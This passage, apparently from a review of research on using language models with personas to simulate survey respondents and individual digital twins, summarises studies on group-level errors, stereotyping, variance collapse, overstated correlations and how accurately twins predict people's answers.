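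The errors on Republicans may come from the opinions that models express by default. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on people's ratings of their answers gave opinions closest to those of wealthier, more educated and politically liberal Americans. If a persona moves the model too little from these defaults, the errors will be largest for the people who differ most from them.

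Verasight's results do not fit this explanation well. Morris and colleagues found a larger error for Democrats than for Republicans, and the simulated forecasts in Verasight's Senate test were 5.7 points too Republican on average. Polling averages for the same races were 3.8 points too Republican, so some of the simulated error may come from something about the 2026 election that also skewed the polls. Still, a liberal slant in the model should have pushed the forecasts toward Democrats.

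The evidence on Black respondents is more consistent, although the size of the error varies. In Verasight's first experiment, which used GPT-4o-mini, the simulated answers of Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average. Morris reported an average error of 8 points across all demographic groups. Errors reached 30 points in some small groups, but part of that may be noise in the human data, since a poll of 1,500 people includes few members of a small group. In the later test by Morris and colleagues, errors by race were mostly in the high single digits. That test used a different model, different questions and different personas, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

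In the Senate test, Verasight compared the simulated voters with a large poll of real ones and found the largest errors among young people, independents who leaned to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. The persona of a 22-year-old independent who did not vote last time contains little that would predict a vote. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in the study by Argyle and colleagues. Yet independents had the smallest error of the three party groups in the test by Morris and colleagues, perhaps because the simulation pulled every group towards an even split and independents were probably closer to one already.

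*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest test of group accuracy. It compares answers from three leading models, which were given personas, with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects from health and crime to technology and education. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

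Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's overall average. The following invented figures show how this can happen when half the population has a degree:

| Share who trust their doctor | Degree | No degree | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | |
| Overall average for both groups | 60% | 60% | 5 |
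| Simulation | 80% | 50% | 10 |

The simulation correctly shows that graduates are more trusting, but a researcher who used the overall average for every education group would be closer to the truth. This comparison somewhat favors the researcher, who needs a survey to know the overall average. But it means that adding a simulated breakdown to an existing survey result can make the estimates less accurate. A company that knows the national figure and wants one for low-income customers would, on average, get a more accurate estimate by using the national figure than by simulating those customers.

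### Stereotyping and flattening

Stereotyping occurs when a label in the persona determines the answer. A simulated farmer might oppose an environmental rule because the persona contains the word "farmer", even if the other details suggest support. Flattening occurs when the simulated members of a group all sound alike, so that 100 farmers oppose the rule for the same reason. The two often occur together, but a model could also flatten a group by giving every member the same opinion when that opinion isn't a stereotype.

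Researchers can test for stereotyping by changing one detail of a persona and keeping the rest the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports a test of this kind in which the models' answers changed with every demographic detail they received, and some of these effects had no counterpart among people. For example, changing "man" to "woman" might change the answer to a question that men and women answer alike. The paper also warns that companies using simulated people to check whether another system treats groups fairly could pass a biased system, because the simulated people bring demographic effects of their own.

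Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group reduced the differences among that group's simulated answers and could produce the answers outsiders attribute to the group instead of those its members give. This is likely because people seldom state their identity when they write about ordinary subjects. A blind person's restaurant review may never mention blindness, while a sighted journalist's article about blind people mentions it repeatedly. A model told to answer as a blind person would therefore draw more on the article than on the review.

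Asking the model the same question repeatedly restores little of the variation within a group. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between the repeated answers was only 12 percent as large as the variation among real people that their personas did not predict. In the main study, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89 percent of the personas when asked about their interest in politics.

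### Do simulations exaggerate or compress group differences?

Chapekis and colleagues found that simulated samples exaggerated differences between demographic groups, but two Verasight reports found differences that were too small. The test by Morris and colleagues found this between the parties, and the Senate test found it between demographic groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which gave models the recorded details of real US survey participants, also found that the simulated groups were more alike than the real ones.

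Part of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers compared different groups. Morris and colleagues describe compression between parties, but they did not find it for Black voters, young people or college graduates, all of whom lean strongly Democratic. Pew's finding is about demographic groups, so both results can be true. The Senate test still conflicts with Pew's finding because it showed compression between demographic groups too, although only in how people would vote.

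How researchers collect the answers could explain more of it. In both Verasight simulations, researchers asked the model for the probability of each answer. When researchers instead ask for one answer per persona, the model often repeats the most likely answer, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The table shows how each method might affect the results for two invented questions. The cautious probabilities are halfway between the true figure and 50 percent.

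| Share in favour | Group A | Group B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax question:** people | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Most common answer in each group | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Cautious probabilities | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| **Parks question:** people | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Most common answer in each group | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious probabilities | 65% | 55% | 10 |

Giving everyone in a group that group's most common answer exaggerates the difference between groups on the tax question, where the majorities disagree. On the parks question, where the majorities agree, it removes the difference and makes support look universal. It could therefore produce both of Pew's findings, exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers. Assigning cautious probabilities to the answers shrinks the difference on both questions, as in Verasight's results.

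Morris and colleagues instructed the model to give "Don't know" a probability of 18 to 35 percent on less familiar policy questions, which may have added to the compression. If 90 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats support a measure, and a quarter of each party moves to "Don't know", support falls to 67.5 and 7.5 percent, and the gap between the parties shrinks from 80 points to 60. The instruction is sensible if that many people really have no opinion, but it makes the parties look too similar if fewer do. Morris and colleagues also tried adding current news to the prompt. The model inferred a national result from it and moved every simulated respondent towards that result, which erased much of the variation between them.

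The personas also differed. Pew gave its models the profiles of actual survey-takers, so the party, ideology and other traits in each profile came from the same person. Morris and colleagues took demographic details from census records, which do not include politics, and used separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. Separate predictions can produce odd combinations. If half the people in a demographic group are Republicans and half voted for Trump, drawing party and vote independently would mean that half the simulated Republicans did not vote for Trump. A language model simulating one of those Republicans would plausibly give a middling approval rating.

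This would blur the differences between parties but leave those between races largely intact, because race came from the census record. Morris and colleagues report this pattern. They checked the predicted traits against national totals, which cannot reveal mismatched combinations of traits, so the explanation remains untested. It is also unlikely to be the only one, because the Senate simulation compressed the differences too, and its personas came from a different source, a population table that Verasight had matched to the 2024 results.

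The direction of the error can change with the question, even when the method stays the same. Ratto found that models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. In Suchecki and Florès's repeated test, which used the same personas and procedure for both questions, GPT-5-mini's answers varied 47 percent more than people's on whether children should learn obedience and 87 percent less on interest in politics.

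The errors also depend on which characteristic defines the groups. In the main study by Suchecki and Florès, personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers and about 70 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. As a share of the total variation among people, these figures are roughly 6 percent for people and 33 percent for the model. A market researcher who divides simulated customers by their values would therefore tend to see much sharper differences between segments than actually exist.

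There is no simple rule yet for which topics lead to which error. Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other parts of people's experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on specific questions. *Necessary for What?* reports nearly the reverse, with models preserving differences in people's circumstances but shrinking or reversing differences in their attitudes, most of all between religions and ethnic groups.

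The Pew and Verasight results are therefore compatible, but the studies used different personas, answer methods, questions and models, so the evidence does not show which of these made the results differ. A direct test would give the same models the same personas and questions twice, asking once for single answers and once for probabilities. Until someone has done this, researchers cannot correct simulated group differences by multiplying them by a fixed number, because the right number might be above one for some questions and below one for others.

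### Evidence from other countries

Most tests use American data, and models have tended to match some countries better than others. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with surveys of values from 107 countries and territories. Without a persona, the models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country in the prompt improved the match for most other countries, but errors remained.

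A comparison with a probability survey in Chile gave more encouraging results. The researchers generated 189,696 simulated profiles with OpenAI, Llama and Qwen models. On questions about trust, accuracy exceeded 90 percent, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. But high accuracy is easiest to achieve when most people agree. If 90 percent of a population distrusts political parties, a program that always answers "distrust" will be right 90 percent of the time.

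Another cross-country test, Chuyao Wang's *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), drew 685 European Social Survey participants from each of 30 countries and had two models answer 42 questions as each participant. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real country averages. The median correlation was −0.03 when the persona contained only gender, age and birth year. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, still well below the 0.98 correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

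The first figure is not surprising, because the model did not know which country it was simulating. But it shows that the differences between simulated countries do not come from differences in the age and sex of their populations. If they did, the correlation would have been well above zero even without the country's name. Wang also tried profiles with up to 20 details, such as income, education and political orientation, and found no consistent further gain. The models' answers seem to depend mostly on the name of the country and to change little in response to details about the person. The match with individual people's answers was negligible in every version.

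A correlation of 0.52 could come from knowledge of a country's opinions or from its reputation, and this test cannot separate the two. Reputation can be wrong. Wang cites research in which people agreed about the typical character of various nations, but the measured traits of those nations' inhabitants did not match that reputation. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found the same problem in outsiders' portrayals of groups.

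The wording of the answer scale could also reverse the results. On some survey scales, a higher number means less of something. One scale for political interest, for example, runs from 1 for "very interested" to 4 for "not at all interested". When the prompt gave only the numbers, the model ranked countries backwards on some of these questions, apparently because it took the highest number to mean the most. It stopped doing this when the prompt said in words what the two ends of the scale meant. Without that explanation, a company comparing markets could mistake the least interested country for the most interested.

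Wang tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with English prompts and personas that did not name national parties. Larger current models might do better, but they would have to beat a simple method that uses no language model: estimating each country's results by averaging those of neighbouring countries in the same survey. Wang found that these estimates were closer to the real averages than those from any version of the simulation, and ranked the countries about as well.

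## Do simulated answers vary and fit together as human answers do?

Much of market research depends on how answers vary between people and which answers tend to occur together. In segmentation, a company sorts its customers into groups with similar combinations of answers, which is possible only if the answers differ. In driver analysis, it looks for the attitudes that best predict an outcome, such as cancelling a subscription. A simulation can get the percentages right for every question and still be useless for both analyses if it combines the answers in ways that people don't.

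The correlation structure of a survey is the full set of correlations between its questions. A regression coefficient is the average difference in one variable that goes with a one-unit difference in another, when the other variables in the analysis stay the same. Suppose 100 people and 100 simulated respondents answer two questions about a streaming service:

| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
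| Find the price too high | 50 | 50 |
| Plan to cancel | 50 | 50 |
| Plan to cancel, among the 50 who find the price too high | 40 | 10 |
| Plan to cancel, among the other 50 | 10 | 40 |

The human and simulated percentages match exactly on both questions. But people who find the price too high are 60 percentage points more likely to plan to cancel, while simulated respondents who find it too high are 60 points less likely. The regression coefficients therefore have opposite signs, as do the correlations (0.6 and −0.6). A company that relied on the simulation would see no reason to cut its price.

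### The study that made the problem known

In a 2024 study, Bisbee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo personas copied from 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and generated 30 simulated respondents for each. The model rated groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though this is a lenient test. The model's ratings of some groups, especially racial and religious ones, varied far less than people's.

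The researchers then used regression to predict each rating from the persona's traits, such as age, education and party. The human and simulated coefficients differed at the 5 percent significance level in 48 percent of cases, whereas only about 5 percent would have differed by chance if the true values had been the same. Of the coefficients that differed, 32 percent had the opposite sign, or about 15 percent of all coefficients. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be significant, so the 48 percent includes some harmless errors. The reversed signs matter more because they would lead an analyst to the opposite conclusion.

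Too little variation also misleads researchers who use a simulation to plan a survey. The number of participants they need is roughly proportional to (standard deviation / difference to detect)². Bisbee and colleagues worked through a study of whether hostility between supporters of the two parties had grown since 2012:

| | Human data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in hostility, in points | 7.8 | 12.5 |
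| Standard deviation, in points | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| (Standard deviation / growth)² | 16.2 | 1.7 |

According to the simulated data, a study with 33 participants would have a 99 percent chance of detecting the growth, but the human data imply that it would need nearly ten times as many.

The results also changed within three months. Bisbee and colleagues sent the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to those from April, but in July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest and warmest ratings were both less extreme.

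### Variance collapse in newer models

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. For 100 of these employees, each model received 11 facts about the person and answered the questions as that person.

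In the median model, the standard deviation of the answers was 55 percent of the human figure for questions about performance and 47 percent for those about engagement, or about 30 and 22 percent of the human variance. On average, the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often.

Some simulations lose less variance. Suchecki and Florès's figures for European personas imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 89 percent of the human variance and GPT-5-mini about 64 percent. But the persona determined far more of the models' answers than of people's, so a simulation can vary nearly as much as people do without varying for the same reasons.

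Losing individual variation can also make answers fit together too well. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a part that depends on the persona and a part that is individual. The persona part is the same for both questions, and the individual parts are unrelated. The correlation between the answers is then:

correlation = persona variance / (persona variance + individual variance)

| | Persona variance | Individual variance | Correlation |
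|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Simulation that keeps a quarter of the individual variance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Simulation that keeps none of it | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, the simulation reproduces the effect of the persona exactly but makes a weak relation between two opinions strong or perfect.

### Beliefs that are too consistent

Barrie and Cerina found such excess consistency when they compared 28 models with the General Social Survey. They measured constraint, which is how strongly people's opinions on some subjects correlate with their opinions on others. One of their measures is the share of all variation explained by a single dimension, such as left to right. Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated data. The models overemphasised the main dimension and missed weaker patterns, such as those that might link support for higher welfare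 spending with support for stricter abortion laws.

When Barrie and Cerina took the persona traits into account, constraint fell far more for the models than for people. This suggests that the persona produces much of the agreement between a simulated respondent's answers, which fits the calculation above.

Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent dimensions the answers to their 15 questions contained. The measure would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single opinion determined them all. The estimate was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A segmentation based on the simulated answers would probably find fewer distinct kinds of people than exist.

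Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, measured 171 correlations between variables such as trust, well-being and income. Their average strength, ignoring sign, was 0.19 among people in the European Social Survey. It was 0.36 for both Qwen3.8-27B and the older Llama 3.3 70B, even though each respondent was simulated in a separate request.

Exaggerated relations between answers can also lead a driver analysis to identify the wrong cause. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes a study by Choi and colleagues of why people share misinformation. The simulated respondents overstated the link between believing a claim and intending to share it. Regressions on their answers gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to people's social networks, which accounted for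 most of the association in the human data. A campaign based on the simulation might try to change attitudes when it should have worked through people's contacts.

### Musical taste: the right average, the wrong pairs

*Tastes without distinction* shows that relations can have about the right strength on average and still be wrong. The study used a 2012 survey in which 9,249 Americans said which of 17 kinds of music they liked. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered as the same people, and each model simulated each person 15 or 30 times.

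For each of the 136 pairs of genres, the researchers measured how strongly liking one went with liking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the simulations. But the correlation between the two sets of 136 values was only 0.06, so knowing which pairs went together in the simulation revealed almost nothing about which pairs went together among people:

| Pair of genres | People | Simulations |
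|---|---|---|
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The simulated respondents also liked too many genres. GPT-4.1's respondents liked 46 percent of the genres on average, compared with 24 percent for people. About 96 percent of them liked classic rock, compared with 51 percent of people. This probably explains part of the weak link between blues and classic rock, because when nearly everyone likes classic rock, liking it does little to predict a person's other tastes.

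The links between taste and social position were wrong too. With other traits held constant, women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, but in the simulations the gap was about 56 points. White respondents were 7.5 points more likely than others to like pop, while simulated white respondents were about 17 points less likely. The simulations also linked higher income too closely to liking classical music and jazz, when income had almost no connection with either among real people. A concert promoter who used these data would market to a stereotype of each audience. All three models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the study does not show whether newer ones have improved.

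### Do the questions in a scale still measure the same thing?

Researchers often measure a trait such as engagement with a scale, which is a set of questions whose answers they combine into one score. Answers to the questions on a scale should correlate with each other, but not so strongly with answers on another scale that the two scores measure the same thing.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models scored higher than people on the first requirement in 79 percent of comparisons, using a standard measure of how well the questions in a scale agree. High scores are normally a good sign, but these were partly due to the missing variation. The models did worse on the second requirement. By a common rule, two related scales were too similar to count as separate in 33 percent of pairs for people and an average of 67 percent for the models.

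The researchers also checked whether the models' answers grouped the questions in the same way as people's answers did. Some resemblance arises by chance, so they compared each result with versions with the questions shuffled. For work performance, all 30 models with a usable result did better than chance. For attitudes to change, only 16 of 37 did, although their raw scores looked fairly good.

The models reproduced the direction of the main relationships. Among the employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. This chain appeared in 36 of the 37 models, but the effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.42 in the median model, compared with 0.16 among people. The researchers also tested seven chains that had no detectable effect among people, and four of them were significant in the models'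 combined data. With only 263 employees, the human sample could have missed some small effects, but a company looking for causes in simulated data would have had little warning that these four might be false.

The study also built regressions on each model's simulated answers and used them to predict real employees' performance. A regression built on data from other employees explained 28 percent of the variation in performance. Regressions from four of the 37 models did at least as well, but those from 20 models predicted worse than giving every employee the average score. These 20 included the model that ranked best on the study's overall measure of similarity to people.

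That overall measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines spread, correlations and several of the other properties. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89, and the best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees scored 0.82. This statistical method generates invented respondents with the same answer percentages and roughly the same correlations as a real sample. Newer language models did not consistently score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, compared with 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.7, and GLM 5.2 scored 0.64, compared with 0.71 for GLM 5.1.

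### Does every real person have a simulated counterpart?

Correlations compare two questions at a time, so they can miss unusual combinations of many answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, instead compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then calculated:

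coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated respondent / distance to the nearest other person

For each distance, they used the value that covers 95 percent of people. If 95 percent of people have another person within 0.30 of them and a simulated respondent within 0.36, the coverage gap is 1.2. A value of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as a second sample of people would. They tested six models on US data from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies:

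| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random in the human proportions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The models did worse than random drawing, which ignores all relations between answers. Random drawing had an advantage because it used the real percentages for each question, and the models did not. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match those percentages, the models did better than random drawing but worse than the copula. Some models produced mainly typical people, so unusual respondents had no simulated counterpart. Others also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person.

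Generating more respondents narrowed the gaps slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while random drawing had reached 1.00. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did better than the small models from the same companies, but neither did as well as the copula.

### What causes the errors?

Robinson tested one possible cause directly, which is asking for several respondents in one request. Researchers often do this to save time, and the study of meat alternatives by Jahn and colleagues requested 50 at once. Robinson had two models answer for 2,000 Europeans, either one or ten per request, with the same profiles and questions. With ten, the average error in the correlations rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for Qwen and from 0.19 to 0.42 for Llama. The order of the correlations from weak to strong stayed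 close to the human one, so the models' main error was to exaggerate how strong the correlations were.

A second experiment showed that earlier answers can cause such changes. Each model was given nine completed respondents, each with a body mass index and a daily sitting time, and then answered for a tenth. In one version heavier people sat more, and in the other Robinson rearranged the same numbers so that heavier people sat less. For Qwen, the correlation among the new respondents across many repetitions was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second. For Llama, it was 0.84 and −0.33. Asking for one respondent at a time avoids this influence, but it made the distributions of individual answers slightly less accurate, and the correlations were still nearly twice as strong as among real people.

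Studies disagree on whether prompting separately for each question makes simulated answers less like human ones. When every question has its own session, only the persona can link a respondent's answers, so any other link between them should disappear. Lam and colleagues found that the relations between answers matched human data better when they asked the whole questionnaire at once, but Choi and colleagues, according to Robinson, found a better match with separate questions. Kumagae and Kaneko showed each model all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three, and the coverage gap shrank for all six models on both surveys. Separate prompting cannot fully explain why simulated answers are too uniform and too consistent, because the models in *Plausible but Not Valid* gave such answers even when they received all 68 questions together.

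Personas may also contain too little information, though this cause has been only partly tested. In the same study, a full profile raised the overall score by 0.18 on average compared with no profile, but adding a description of changes at the person's workplace made no difference. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) introduces SSDataBench, which compares 15 models with seven social surveys on patterns ranging from single answers to the order of events in people's lives. The paper reports limitations when the models receive few details about each person, and preliminary evidence that training on data from the field helps.

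A model could still give varied answers for people who share a profile, so a short persona alone does not explain variance collapse. To test how close the models' answers were to the typical one for each profile, Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of people with that profile and correlated it with individual answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but 0.44 for the real people with those profiles.

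The training that makes chatbots helpful may encourage such typical answers. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier research in which training on people's ratings made a model's output less diverse, but they stress that this research does not show that such training caused the loss of variation in their survey. Jang and colleagues' comparison of small models before and after instruction training suggests a similar effect, but it did not use human survey answers. A direct test would give the same personas and questions to a model before and after this training and compare the spread of its answers with people's.

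*Tastes without distinction* suggests that the same training makes models too agreeable, which would explain why simulated people liked so much music, but the researchers did not test this. Agreeableness explains less of the Lithuanian results, where the models were only slightly more prone than people to agree regardless of the question. Their avoidance of the ends of the scale was a larger problem.

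Simple changes to the settings or the prompt have not solved the problem. When Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, no model's coverage gap changed by more than 0.033. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real employees' answers closed the gap between simulated and human answers.

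## Can a simulated copy of one person predict that person's answers?

A persona defined only by age, sex and party fits millions of people, so it cannot explain why two of them disagree. Makers of digital twins try to solve this by giving the model far more information about one person.

### How to build and test a twin

The researcher collects a long interview or several hundred survey answers from a person. The model receives this material with a new question and predicts how the person would answer. To test this simulated copy, the researcher keeps some of the person's answers out of the prompt and asks the model to predict them. The test must also exclude questions that the remaining material already answers. For example, if the interview mentions a husband, the model can infer "married" directly from the text.

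The best-known simulated copies of individuals come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults, who each spoke with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script covering subjects from childhood to health, money and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants gave about 6,500 words of answers on average.

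The participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games with real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question to find overlap and dropped 27 survey questions, which left 150 for the main test.

### Normalised accuracy and the most common answer

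Normalised accuracy is a twin's accuracy as a percentage of the test-retest ceiling, which is the share of answers the person repeats when asked again. If a twin matches 68 percent of a person's answers and the person repeats 80 percent of them, the twin's normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85 percent.

If the person isn't retested, a raw score can make their AI twin look less accurate than it is. In Prolific's *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, only 1.3 percent of shoppers and their twins chose the same product. But a shopper choosing again among many similar computer monitors might not pick the same one either.

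Normalised accuracy can also make a twin look better than it is. Suppose that 60 percent of people's answers are simply the most common answer to the question. A program that always gives the most common answer would then have a normalised accuracy of 60 / 80 = 75 percent, although it has no information about anyone. A fairer measure of what the twin adds is how much of the remaining distance it covers:

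gain over guessing = (twin − most common answer) / (retest − most common answer)

For this twin, the gain is (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 40 percent. A vendor could advertise the 85 percent figure without mentioning the 40 percent gain.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues' first analysis, which used GPT-4o, is the source of a widely quoted result. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the interview twins reached a normalised accuracy of about 85 percent on the General Social Survey, against about 70 percent for simulations based only on demographics. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns below give both measures for their new results:

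| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
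| Model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Twins built from demographics predicted a person's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. An interview closed half the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The twins built from demographics also resembled one another more than they resembled people. They agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75 percent of the time, but with their own human counterpart only 61 percent. For twins built from interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent, respectively.

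Some of the gain comes from finding answers that participants had already stated or implied in the interview. They had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and had stated or implied it for about four in ten. One man had said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so a model can infer that he has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained such clues for 70 percent of questions about facts and behaviour but only 26 percent of those about political attitudes and votes. On questions where the interview contained no clear clue, the interview twins still beat the demographic ones by about five points.

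Results on the other tasks were more mixed. The interview twins' personality scores correlated with people's at 0.83, which sounds excellent. However, this figure compares the pattern of five traits within each person, and many people have similar patterns. The twins built from demographics reached 0.73 on the same measure. A stricter test is whether a twin can tell who is more outgoing or more generous than others. The correlations across people were lower:

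| Task | Interview twins | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, ordered scales | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 |

In the games, participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. No twin predicted their choices better than the sample average did, and the interviews did not improve the predictions. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn a player the most money. In the five experiments, the interview twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of about five.

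Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Other academics can apply for the survey answers, but the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot rebuild the twins to check them.

### Ordinary statistical methods do as well or better

Park and colleagues also tested decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that predicts an answer by repeatedly splitting people into groups. The trees used each person's demographics and other survey answers, but not the interview, and did about as well as the best twins. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. About 200 such answers were enough to match the interview twins.

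A researcher who can ask a few hundred people a new question may therefore not need a language model to predict everyone else's answers. A simulated copy of a person is more useful when nobody has answered the question yet.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. They gave three open models each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 others. Each of those 14 questions had usable answers from about 600 people.

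| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, a combination of many decision trees | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached roughly 90 percent of the random forest's accuracy without learning from other respondents. Always giving the most common answer reaches 80 percent of the random forest's accuracy. The prompt included the overall percentages for each question, so a model could have used this strategy and answered 46.6 percent of questions correctly while ignoring the person altogether. Information about the person added at most 5.5 percentage points for the language models and 11.7 for the random forest. The survey had no retest to measure how consistently people repeat their own answers, so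 nobody knows how close either method came to the highest accuracy possible.

The language models did best on questions tied to party loyalty. They averaged 67 percent accuracy on which party would most improve welfare, slightly above the random forest. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, they averaged 23 percent, compared with 56 percent for the random forest. The question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but the random forest was tested on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models cautious on this subject. Removing that training from gpt-oss made its answers to this question less accurate, so the evidence for their explanation is weak.

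### Twins on unfamiliar questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which Gupta covered for Science News in September 2026, is the broadest test of digital twins so far. It used a public dataset of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

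This study gave partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.83. The correlation is calculated across people answering the same question.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
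| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of earlier answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

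A correlation of 0.20 is still too low for most decisions about individuals. Suppose a company uses twins to pick the half of its customers who are most interested in an offer. If interest and the twins' predictions both follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of the customers it picks will be in the more interested half, compared with 50 percent for a random choice. With a correlation of 0.57, as on Park and colleagues' survey questions, the figure would be about 69 percent.

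Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7 by combining interviews with survey answers.

The simulated twins were often too knowledgeable and too rational. They answered every factual question about fees correctly, while people made mistakes. People also tend to stay with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had memorised the famous result.

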